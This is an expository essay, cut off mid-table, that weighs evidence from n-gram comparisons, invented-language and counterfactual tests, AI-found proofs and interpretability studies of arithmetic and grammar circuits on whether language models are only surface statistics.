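In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained transformers with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For every prediction a network made on new stories, he checked whether some rule based on word counts in the training stories would have made the same prediction.

Besides keeping a token as it stands, as an ordinary n-gram rule does, Nguyen's rules can drop it, which closes the gap it leaves, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. Applied to up to seven tokens of context, these options give 378 different rules. Each rule turns the context into a pattern and predicts the next token t from how often t followed that pattern in training:

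$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } t \text{ follows the pattern}}{\text{number of times any token follows the pattern}}.$$

One of the new stories is about a rhinoceros named Roxy and contains the sentence "Roxy loved to climb." After "Roxy loved to", the network's top prediction was "play". The name is two tokens, "R" and "oxy", and "oxy loved" occurs only four times in the training stories, so a count of exact matches has very little data to use. The rule closest to the network's prediction matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to", which covers sentences that begin "She loved to" or "He loved to". Its top prediction was also "play". Even the closest rule sometimes has a different top prediction from the network. The next sentence begins "She climbed", and after "She" the network's top prediction was "would", while the closest rule correctly predicted "climb".

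On 100 new stories, the closest rule and the network had the same top prediction 79 percent of the time. On Wikipedia articles, the figure was 68 percent, both for a network with 1.4 billion parameters and for one with 160 million.

These percentages are high, but Nguyen picked the closest rule separately for each context, after seeing what the network had predicted. He calls his rules descriptive rather than explanatory because they give no way to know in advance which of the 378 will fit. He points out that choosing afterwards would give perfect agreement if the set included a rule that always predicts "play", another that always predicts "climb", and so on through the vocabulary.

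| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest exact match, up to seven tokens | 57% | 44% |
| Exact matches, with the best length picked in hindsight | 65% | 53% |
| The same, but rules may also drop tokens | 71% | 59% |
| The same, but rules may also use wildcards | 79% | 68% |

Only the fixed rule in the first row is one that a computer could follow without consulting the network, and it disagrees with the network on more than half of the Wikipedia tokens. The second row improves on the first because the number of tokens to use is chosen in hindsight. The later rows improve through a mixture of hindsight and better rules.

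Nguyen's rules are more informative than "always predict 'play'". As he added longer and more flexible rules, the closest rule's full list of probabilities also moved closer to the network's, which couldn't have happened if each rule put all its probability on one word. A considerable gap remained. Turning the closest rule's probabilities into the network's would require moving an average of 27 percent of the total probability to other tokens on TinyStories, and 39 percent on Wikipedia.

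The agreement is also partly a result of how predictable the text is. Word counts and a grammar would both continue "Once upon a" with "time", so agreement on such tokens doesn't show which method the network uses. The choice of rule is more informative. In the Roxy example, the network's prediction looks as though the name hardly matters and "loved to" matters a great deal. Something in the network determines which parts of a context matter, and Nguyen found that this selection improves with training, since the closest rule's own first choice matched the real text more and more often. It could be a sense of grammar or a further layer of statistics, and his experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

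He thinks the best current models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that rules about categories of words, rather than particular tokens, might describe these models. A deflationist could welcome that idea, but only by giving up much of the original claim. A rule for what follows any verb of liking is no longer a count of which tokens occur together, and is closer to a rule of grammar.

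### Longer matches in more text

Counts might do better with more text and no seven-token limit. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed five trillion tokens to build the largest n-gram model up to that time. For any context, the model finds the longest ending that occurs in the index and counts the tokens that follow it there. If the last fifteen tokens occur in the index but the last sixteen don't, it uses the last fifteen.

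The test used 360 billion tokens of the index and excluded documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. The method gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a model that uses only the last four tokens. When it found a match of at least fifteen tokens, it was right more than three quarters of the time. But even in a collection this large, the median match was only six tokens long.

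Its correct predictions were mostly completions, such as the rest of "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was much worse at predicting the first token of a name, where the right answer depends on which college the person attended.

Besides comparing the counts with human writing, Liu and colleagues compared them with Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters. The counts and the models tended to be right about different tokens. Where a Llama model gave the correct token a very low probability, the counts still predicted it correctly more than 20 percent of the time. Mixing the two sets of predictions reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by up to 73 percent. If the neural models had been carrying out the same longest-match count on the same text, mixing in the counts would not have reduced perplexity. However, Meta trained Llama 2 on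 its own text collection, so some of the improvement may come from passages that were not in the models' training data.

One of their findings supports the deflationist view. When the largest Llama model always chose the most probable next token, its text matched longer stretches of the index than human writing does, and larger models matched slightly longer stretches than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models memorize more and are more inclined to copy.

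A transformer would be an odd choice for storing a table of counts. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) built random n-gram models, generated 50,000 strings from each, and trained transformers and traditional counting methods on the strings. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the learned probabilities are exactly right. In one task, with eight symbols and contexts of five, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities for the next symbol. The best counting method had an error of 3, and the best transformer had an error of 67.

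When similar contexts had similar continuations, the transformer's error on a task of the same size fell to 4.6. In the largest task, with 256 symbols and contexts of eleven, its error was 34, compared with 90 for counting. These transformers were poor at learning a table of unrelated entries and much better when the entries followed a pattern. Bigger networks can memorize more, but language has many similar contexts, so it has many patterns for a network to use.

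### Counting within the prompt

The strongest evidence for a counting procedure comes from a task where the training text can't supply the counts. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) built each example in *In-Context Language Learning* from 10 to 20 strings generated by a small random machine. Each machine had between 4 and 12 states. In each state it could emit only certain symbols, and each symbol led to a particular next state. Every example used a different machine, and the test machines were all new, so to predict well a network had to work out the language from the strings in the example.

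Transformers did this better than nine other kinds of network. With enough training, they also beat an n-gram count of the strings in the prompt. To find out how the transformers did this, Akyürek and colleagues compared a twelve-layer transformer's predictions with those of several known methods, using the same distance measure as Nguyen.

| Method | Share of probability that would have to move to match the transformer |
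|---|---|
| A small network that receives only n-gram frequencies from the prompt and learns how to weight them | 16% |
| A count of what followed the last two symbols | 21% |
| A standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine | 31% |
| The machine's true probabilities | 36% |

The transformer's predictions were closer to reweighted counts than to the truth. A two-layer transformer came closest to a count that uses only the last symbol. In the attention weights of an eight-layer network, the researchers also found a unit that did what counting requires. When the input ended in "nh", the unit attended to whatever had followed "nh" earlier in the prompt. It didn't seem to attend more to places where the machine had been in the same state.

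For this task, "it counts which symbols follow which" is a good description of all or much of the procedure. The network has learned a method of counting that it applies to new material, much as the networks in the last section learned a method of adding. It isn't retrieving counts from its training data, because the language wasn't in that data. The method also seems useful for real language. When Akyürek and colleagues built ready-made units for this kind of counting into models with 340 million parameters, perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6.7 percent.

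The resemblance may not be the whole explanation. Akyürek and colleagues could tell from a transformer's activations whether the machine was in the same state at two points, more accurately than they could with other kinds of network. They didn't test whether the transformer used this information, although larger models did use their belief states in the intervention by Balcells and colleagues.

### Invented languages

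In ordinary text, the familiar continuation is usually also the right one, so it is hard to tell whether a model is using word counts or rules. To distinguish the two, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, asked models to write in invented languages that were described in plain English, without example sentences. The languages use features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so a model that relied on familiar wording would tend to make mistakes.

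They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained, and Qwen in two modes, with and without written working before the answer. They count these as five models, none of which is close to the current frontier. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule. The "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis they tested is essentially the surface-statistics claim.

In the easiest tasks, the models had to write stories. The first task was to write one in ordinary English. The second was also to write in English, but the prompt included a list of rare letter pairs. The third was to write in a new language built from those pairs. If letter pairs appeared in the output just because they were in the prompt, the second and third tasks should have given similar results. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was zero in the first task, 0.2 percent in the second and 57 percent in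 the third. OLMo and Qwen with working showed the same pattern. Llama barely used the pairs, and its results for the second and third tasks were not reliably different.

The prompts also differed in other wording, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the change in what the pairs were for. But it does rule out mere echoing for most of the models. A deflationist could fairly explain where the ability comes from by pointing out that training text is full of instructions followed by writing that obeys them. To use the ability, though, a model still has to tell whether it should build words from the listed pairs or ignore them, and a count of letter pairs can't make that distinction.

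In another set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", as in "The dog chased baked-qw the cat". In a second version, the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. This goes against a strong pattern in language, because verbs that occur close together are usually related in meaning. In the second version, the paired verbs scored lower on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning for every model, including Llama. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, so the extra demand seems to have made the task harder.

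The translation tasks provide the best evidence, because they have an answer key. In one of them, two invented languages use the same three endings for different tenses:

| Tense | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

To translate a past-tense verb, a model has to replace -qw with -jx. If it copies the ending, it produces a verb in the future tense. The translation has to satisfy about fifteen such constraints at once, including ones on word order, possession and family relationships. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by repeating fragments of the prompt.

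The hardest task removes that shortcut because its answers share no characters with the prompt. The answers are mostly digits and punctuation marks, and where the prompt has "two", for example, the answer has "2". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with working had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Across the translation tasks, Qwen with working sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

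The researchers also checked whether the answers could have come from the models' training text. They searched eight large text collections for 19 telling phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Then they gave twelve versions of the translation prompts to Liu and colleagues' infini-gram index. For eleven of them, none of the collections gave a correct next token. Longest-match counting therefore fails on a task that Qwen sometimes gets completely right.

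This is good evidence against the surface-statistics claim for Qwen when it writes out its working, and weaker evidence for the other models. Qwen did far worse on the hardest task without its working. The written steps may break the task into small pieces, such as finding that -qw marks the past and then looking up the ending for the past. Each piece is easy and might need little more than a lookup in the prompt, but choosing the right lookups and carrying the results forward amounts to following the rules.

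Zimmerman and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They say they have shown that some outputs depend on the meaning of the instructions, using "meaning" in a functional sense that doesn't imply human understanding. They don't claim to have demonstrated reasoning. They accept that success doesn't reveal how a model represents a rule, and that failure could mean either that the model hasn't represented the rule or that it can't produce the unfamiliar symbols. They also stress that surface form still strongly affects the models, which did worse the less the output looked like English. They set aside what Bender, Gebru and colleagues originally meant by the phrase, so their results don't bear on whether a model has communicative intentions.

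### Familiar problems with a change

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea earlier, in 2023. They gave GPT-4 and other models tasks the models could already do, but with one assumption changed. One task was addition in base nine, where one carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 25 + 37 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. A model that falls back on the familiar sum will answer 62. The models generally did worse on the altered tasks, though often well above chance.

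GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, did something similar with school mathematics. It turned word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models that did well on the original problems could lose accuracy on the new versions.

Such drops show that part of the original score depended on familiar material. They do not prove that the models were only reciting, as people often claim, because a model that could only recall stored answers would fail nearly all of the altered problems, and these models still solved many of them. Most likely, the models combine recall, shortcuts and some more general method, in proportions that vary with the task. In experiments with ciphers, models also tend towards familiar wording, and people make comparable mistakes when a problem only looks like one they know.

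These scores also come from 2023 and 2024 models, and we can infer little about later models from a drop in one model's accuracy. The tests still provide a useful warning about benchmarks, which Zimmerman and colleagues repeat. The version of OLMo that scored zero on their hardest translation task gets 87.6 percent on the word problems that GSM-Symbolic was built from.

### A new algorithm

An unsolved problem is a stronger test than any altered problem, because no text contains the answer. This matters for an objection in *I Had A Dream*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A colleague he dreamed about suggests that a supposed AI might only be searching a lookup table of answers written by humans. Until recently, a critic could suspect that a model's most impressive answers were adapted from some obscure page in its training text.

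Later that year, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported a result that is hard to explain in this way. It concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If a cable between towns A and B costs 1, between B and C 2, and between A and C 3, the minimum spanning tree consists of the first two cables, which connect all three towns at a total cost of 3. An easy way to find the tree is to repeatedly add the cheapest remaining link that doesn't close a loop, but this requires sorting the links by cost, which takes longer than reading through them.

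For decades, researchers wanted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had one that makes random choices. The best one without randomness missed the target by a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below five for any network anyone could build. Aaronson calls closing this gap a huge open problem, and his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 23, 2026). They write that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual input from people. Their own work was checking, simplifying and clarifying the result.

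Retrieval can't account for this, because there was no such algorithm to retrieve. Surface counting can't plausibly account for it either. Counts can indicate which words usually come next in a paper about algorithms, but a proof is right only if its steps fit together, and a fluent wrong step looks much like a correct one. A system that only counts would also have no realistic chance of finding a correct proof by making a great many attempts. Suppose counts narrowed every token to two candidates, and a proof needed the right one in each of 1,000 places. There would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, versions to try. A model that searches successfully must have a much better way of deciding which attempts are promising.

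We still don't know what that way is. The model might have adapted techniques from related problems, tried and rejected hundreds of ideas, or found a general principle and worked out its consequences. The finished proof sometimes narrows the possibilities. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, discusses another AI result, about coloring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Aubrey de Grey showed in 2018 that this takes at least five colors, using a special arrangement of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised the minimum to six, he assumed its model had searched cleverly for a larger arrangement.

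He was wrong. The proof shows that if five colors were enough, a mathematically better-behaved five-coloring would also have to exist, and then shows that none does. Mathematicians had studied similar colorings before, but had not used them to draw a conclusion about all colorings. A deflationist can fairly call this a recombination of existing ideas, as much human mathematics is, but it isn't a recombination of word sequences, because the old idea had not been used for this purpose in any earlier text.

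Even so, a proof explains why a conclusion is true and usually leaves out the false starts and hunches that led to it. For the spanning-tree algorithm, three people also rewrote the argument before publishing it, so the paper is weak evidence of the steps the model took. It also doesn't show how the same model completes "Once upon a", where simply counting which word usually comes next would be enough.

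## Evidence from inside large models

Because a language model runs on a computer, researchers with access to it can record every number it calculates, change any of those numbers and run it again. It is harder to work out what the numbers do. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that someone could write a whole model down as one formula and still have no explanation of its behavior in a particular case.

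### Probes, interventions and tracing

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use parts of speech as an example. For "The cat meows for dinner", the probe receives the activations for each word and should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

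Some of that success may come from the probe itself. A powerful enough classifier can learn almost any task, whatever the activations contain. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case, in which researchers attach a language model to a trained image-recognition network and train the language model to write captions. Technically the language model is a probe, but its fluent captions don't show that the image network represents English. Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. These are less likely to learn the task themselves, but they miss any information stored in a more complicated form.

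Even a fair probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, even though the pond does nothing with that information.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can disable neurons by setting their activations to zero or to an average value. They can also copy activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another, which is called patching. If the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, that is evidence that those activations carry the information and the model uses it. The Othello and belief-state experiments used such interventions.

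If setting some neurons to zero changes a model's answers, that doesn't by itself show that those neurons store the relevant facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates this with questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons in a small Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the twelve neurons the values they had taken on *other* capital questions, the answers hardly changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question, so they carried little information about which country the question was about. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and setting them to zero removed it.

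Tracing goes further by trying to follow a whole chain of steps. Single neurons are hard to label because most respond to several unrelated things. So to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature drives the others and drew the result as a graph.

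The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly. It also copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

Davies and Khakzar place the study of circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) at Marr's algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues place it at the implementation level.

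### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a stored association between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

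To test the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin would still have answered "Austin". Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

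The second case is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. So although the model writes one token at a time, its computation of the rhyme began well before the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. In a poem about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "peaceful night". In the couplet, the same kind of change had no effect at any token other than the line break.

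So a model that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether their features missed the plans in the other half or the model had none.

The third case is 36 + 59. One path in the graph estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

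If the paths are separate, interfering with one should leave the other's contribution intact. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the final 9 of 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. These results support the division into two paths more strongly than they support the details of the explanation.

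The feature that combines 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Counts of which tokens tend to occur together wouldn't explain why the model uses the same feature for a citation and a sum.

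The model looks up 6 + 9 in a memorized table, as deflationists can point out and as most adults do, but the lookup is one step in a longer procedure. A table of digit pairs needs only 100 entries, while there are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model incorrectly described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

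Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They published successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The three cases therefore refute the claim that language models *never* use intermediate steps or plan ahead, but they don't show how often models do either.

### Two accounts of addition

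In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four models that anyone can download, including two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation. The researchers plotted when each of these neurons was active and found simple patterns. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

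No such neuron can solve 226 − 68 alone. But suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 140 to 165, and a third to every answer ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points, and every other number gets two or fewer. The real neurons vary in strength, but Nikankin and colleagues think they combine in this way.

The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types of heuristic and then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy started at about 95 percent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the disabled heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Several heuristics apply to each problem, so when one type is disabled, others usually still favor the right answer.

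Surprisingly, more heuristics applied, on average, to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right. But their combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a tidier conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number *a* partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on four circles. For a circle with period T, the coordinates are

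$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalized helix. To add two numbers, one adds their turns on each circle and ignores any full turns:

| Period | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Sum, ignoring full turns | What it tells us about the answer |
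|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The smaller periods help prevent answers that are slightly off, as the extra frequencies did in Nanda and colleagues' network. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

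To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took prompts with the wrong first number and patched in the activations for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Patching in values calculated from the helix formula, which has nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while values from a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. GPT-J's middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

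The evidence for the rotation itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the first two into the third. They assume that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as in the Clock procedure, though it is disputed whether trained networks use that procedure. They also say that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

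### Do the accounts conflict?

The two accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and it could also be detecting a position on the circle with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues mention such circular patterns but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The accounts differ mainly on how the computation is organized. In the heuristic account, separate neurons each push the model towards certain answers, whereas in the helix account, the model first represents the sum and later layers turn that representation into an answer.

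Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that bear on this question, though they weren't designed to settle it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Earlier work showed that the model represents the months in a circle, which is easy to detect with a probe. An obvious guess is that the model answers by moving six steps round this circle, from August to February.

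The guess was wrong. The circle was present at the word "August", but where the model combined the month with the six, it appeared only several layers after the combination. The model combined them by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, and 8 + 6 is 14. When the researchers patched the relevant activations from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When they patched "6 + 8" into a month question, it tended to answer "February". When the model gave the wrong month, patching revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, as it might with the 30 it got for twenty months after October.

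This is evidence that the model represents the sum at a separate stage, since the same 14 can lead to a number or a month. Yet the neurons that produce the sum look a lot like a bag of heuristics. Feucht and colleagues found 28 of them in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. Disabling them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the *other* neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. One neuron responds to odd sums. When the researchers disabled it and its counterpart for even sums, the model shifted probability to neighboring answers that were odd when they should have been even, or the reverse.

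Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle. So, at least in this model, the same machinery can be described neuron by neuron as narrow rules, or as a whole group in terms of positions on a circle.

### Why "statistics or algorithm" is a poor choice

An algorithm is any definite procedure for getting from an input to an output, so the bag of heuristics is an algorithm too. The procedure is to check which conditions the two numbers meet, add the corresponding points to each possible answer, and choose the answer with the highest score. A programmer could write it down and run it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) nevertheless sorts earlier studies into an algorithmic group and a heuristic one, and the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* draws the same contrast.

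It is also statistical in the standard sense, since training fitted every condition and every score to data, and so is the helix.

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" in a narrower sense, to mean a robust, general method such as the column addition that children learn. They contrast it with both memorization and heuristics. The contrast is reasonable under that definition, and the mistakes of Llama 3 8B are evidence that it uses heuristics. In the broad sense, even a lookup table follows an algorithm, so following one doesn't make a model's method robust or general.

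More useful questions are how many cases a procedure covers and where it breaks down. Nikankin and colleagues selected about 3,200 neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B. About 500,000 addition problems have both numbers and the answer between 0 and 1,000, which is more than 150 problems for each neuron. There are too few neurons for each to store the answer to one problem, so they must rely on patterns that many problems share.

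### Grammar inside the model

Nobody has decoded grammar in as much detail as addition, but researchers study it with the same methods. One test case is the dependency between a "filler" and a "gap". In "What did the dog chase?", the filler "what" is the thing chased and would normally follow the verb, but it comes first and leaves a gap after "chase". "The ball that the dog chased" has a similar gap after "chased". If altering one part of a network changes how it handles both constructions in the same way, the network probably uses some of the same machinery for both, even though their words and word order differ.

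Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 study by Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald himself that used interventions to find shared structure of this kind. They also cite evidence that models use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. In their view, models represent the kinds of structure that linguists propose, although a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong and doesn't always generalize as a person's would.

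Lindsey and colleagues found something similar for word meanings. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the features they labeled multilingual were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. This worked only when they activated the new features at about four times their normal strength, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the three prompts have hardly any words in common, so a rule about neighboring words in English couldn't have had this effect in Chinese.

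Futrell and Mahowald warn that interventions can also mislead. To test whether a model follows a grammatical rule, researchers must first match the parts of the rule with patterns in the activations. If the matching method is flexible enough, they can find structure that isn't there, just as they can with a powerful probe.

### More than one interpretation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

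Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two layers of three neurons. Many parts of it could do the whole task alone, and each had several valid interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by intervention, and both passed perfectly. They therefore couldn't determine from the standard tests which algorithm the network was using, even though they could examine all of it.

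Yavuz looked for the same problem in pretrained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, starting from a demonstration in which the company Goodfire gave a larger Qwen model a riddle about *The Lion King*. To get the answer, "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the Qwen model, it answered "Simba" instead.

Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions and patched in twelve neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone. In 26 of 32 cases, the model's answer then began with the intermediate name, which never happened with random neurons. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate name, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. No one of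 these subsets can therefore be called the place where the model takes the second step.

Part of the effect may also have come from disrupting the model. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question weakened the right answer too, and these small models often gave the intermediate name by mistake even without patching. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the Dallas result, because the model had to get from California to its capital, Sacramento.

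The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits doesn't hold up when researchers switch to an equally defensible analysis, and that the resulting circuits don't all function alike. Models can also differ in what they can do with the same kind of representation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports this for circular patterns in how models represent numbers, which it describes as universal. In its experiments with models trained from scratch on addition, the kind of representation that emerged depended partly on the tokens and the training method.

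These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the one algorithm a model uses. They are less of a problem for testing the surface-statistics claim, because that claim fails if every remaining explanation uses something besides word counts. An account based only on the words in the prompt doesn't explain why changing the neurons that carry "California" produces "Sacramento", whichever neurons those are and however many other groups could do the same job.

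Millière, in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's original article, is hopeful about finding the algorithms too, and thinks these methods will let researchers test "which algorithms statistical learners converge on" when they solve linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm, but they don't expect to find a circuit that exactly matches a rule from a linguistics textbook, because a model spreads its work over many neurons and much of that work is approximate. They suggest that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithm is the real one. Addition is already an example, since researchers can show that Llama 3.1 8B represents the sum before it names a month but still can't say exactly how it turns 14 into February.

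## Behaviour that statistical explanations predict

Researchers can sometimes correctly predict what a model will do from its training text and training objective, without knowing which algorithm it runs. Calling a model "statistical" can therefore explain something, but often it doesn't. Suppose a model correctly counts a list of 30 letters but miscounts a list of 29, and someone says both times that this is just statistics. The remark would fit the opposite results equally well, so nobody could have used it to predict which list the model would miscount.

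A statistical explanation is more useful if it specifies a statistic, implies what would happen if that statistic changed, and rules out a rival account. In the counting example, the statistic is how often each number appears in ordinary text. People write "30" more often than "29", so a model trained on their text should do better when the answer is 30. If people wrote "29" more often, the advantage should reverse. The rival account is that the model reliably counts the letters one at a time, in which case one letter more or less would hardly affect its accuracy. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29.

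### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this prediction and several others from the training task, which is to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregression). They compare their approach to one that biologists use. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, while scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. From this, biologists can predict without examining a bird's brain that nutcrackers have the better spatial memory, and they do.

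McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They also predicted higher accuracy when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding simple ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode one, you move each letter back. This procedure is the same whether the hidden message is a sensible sentence or a string of unlikely words, yet the probability of the message made a large difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

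| Task | What varied | GPT-4, more probable case | GPT-4, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
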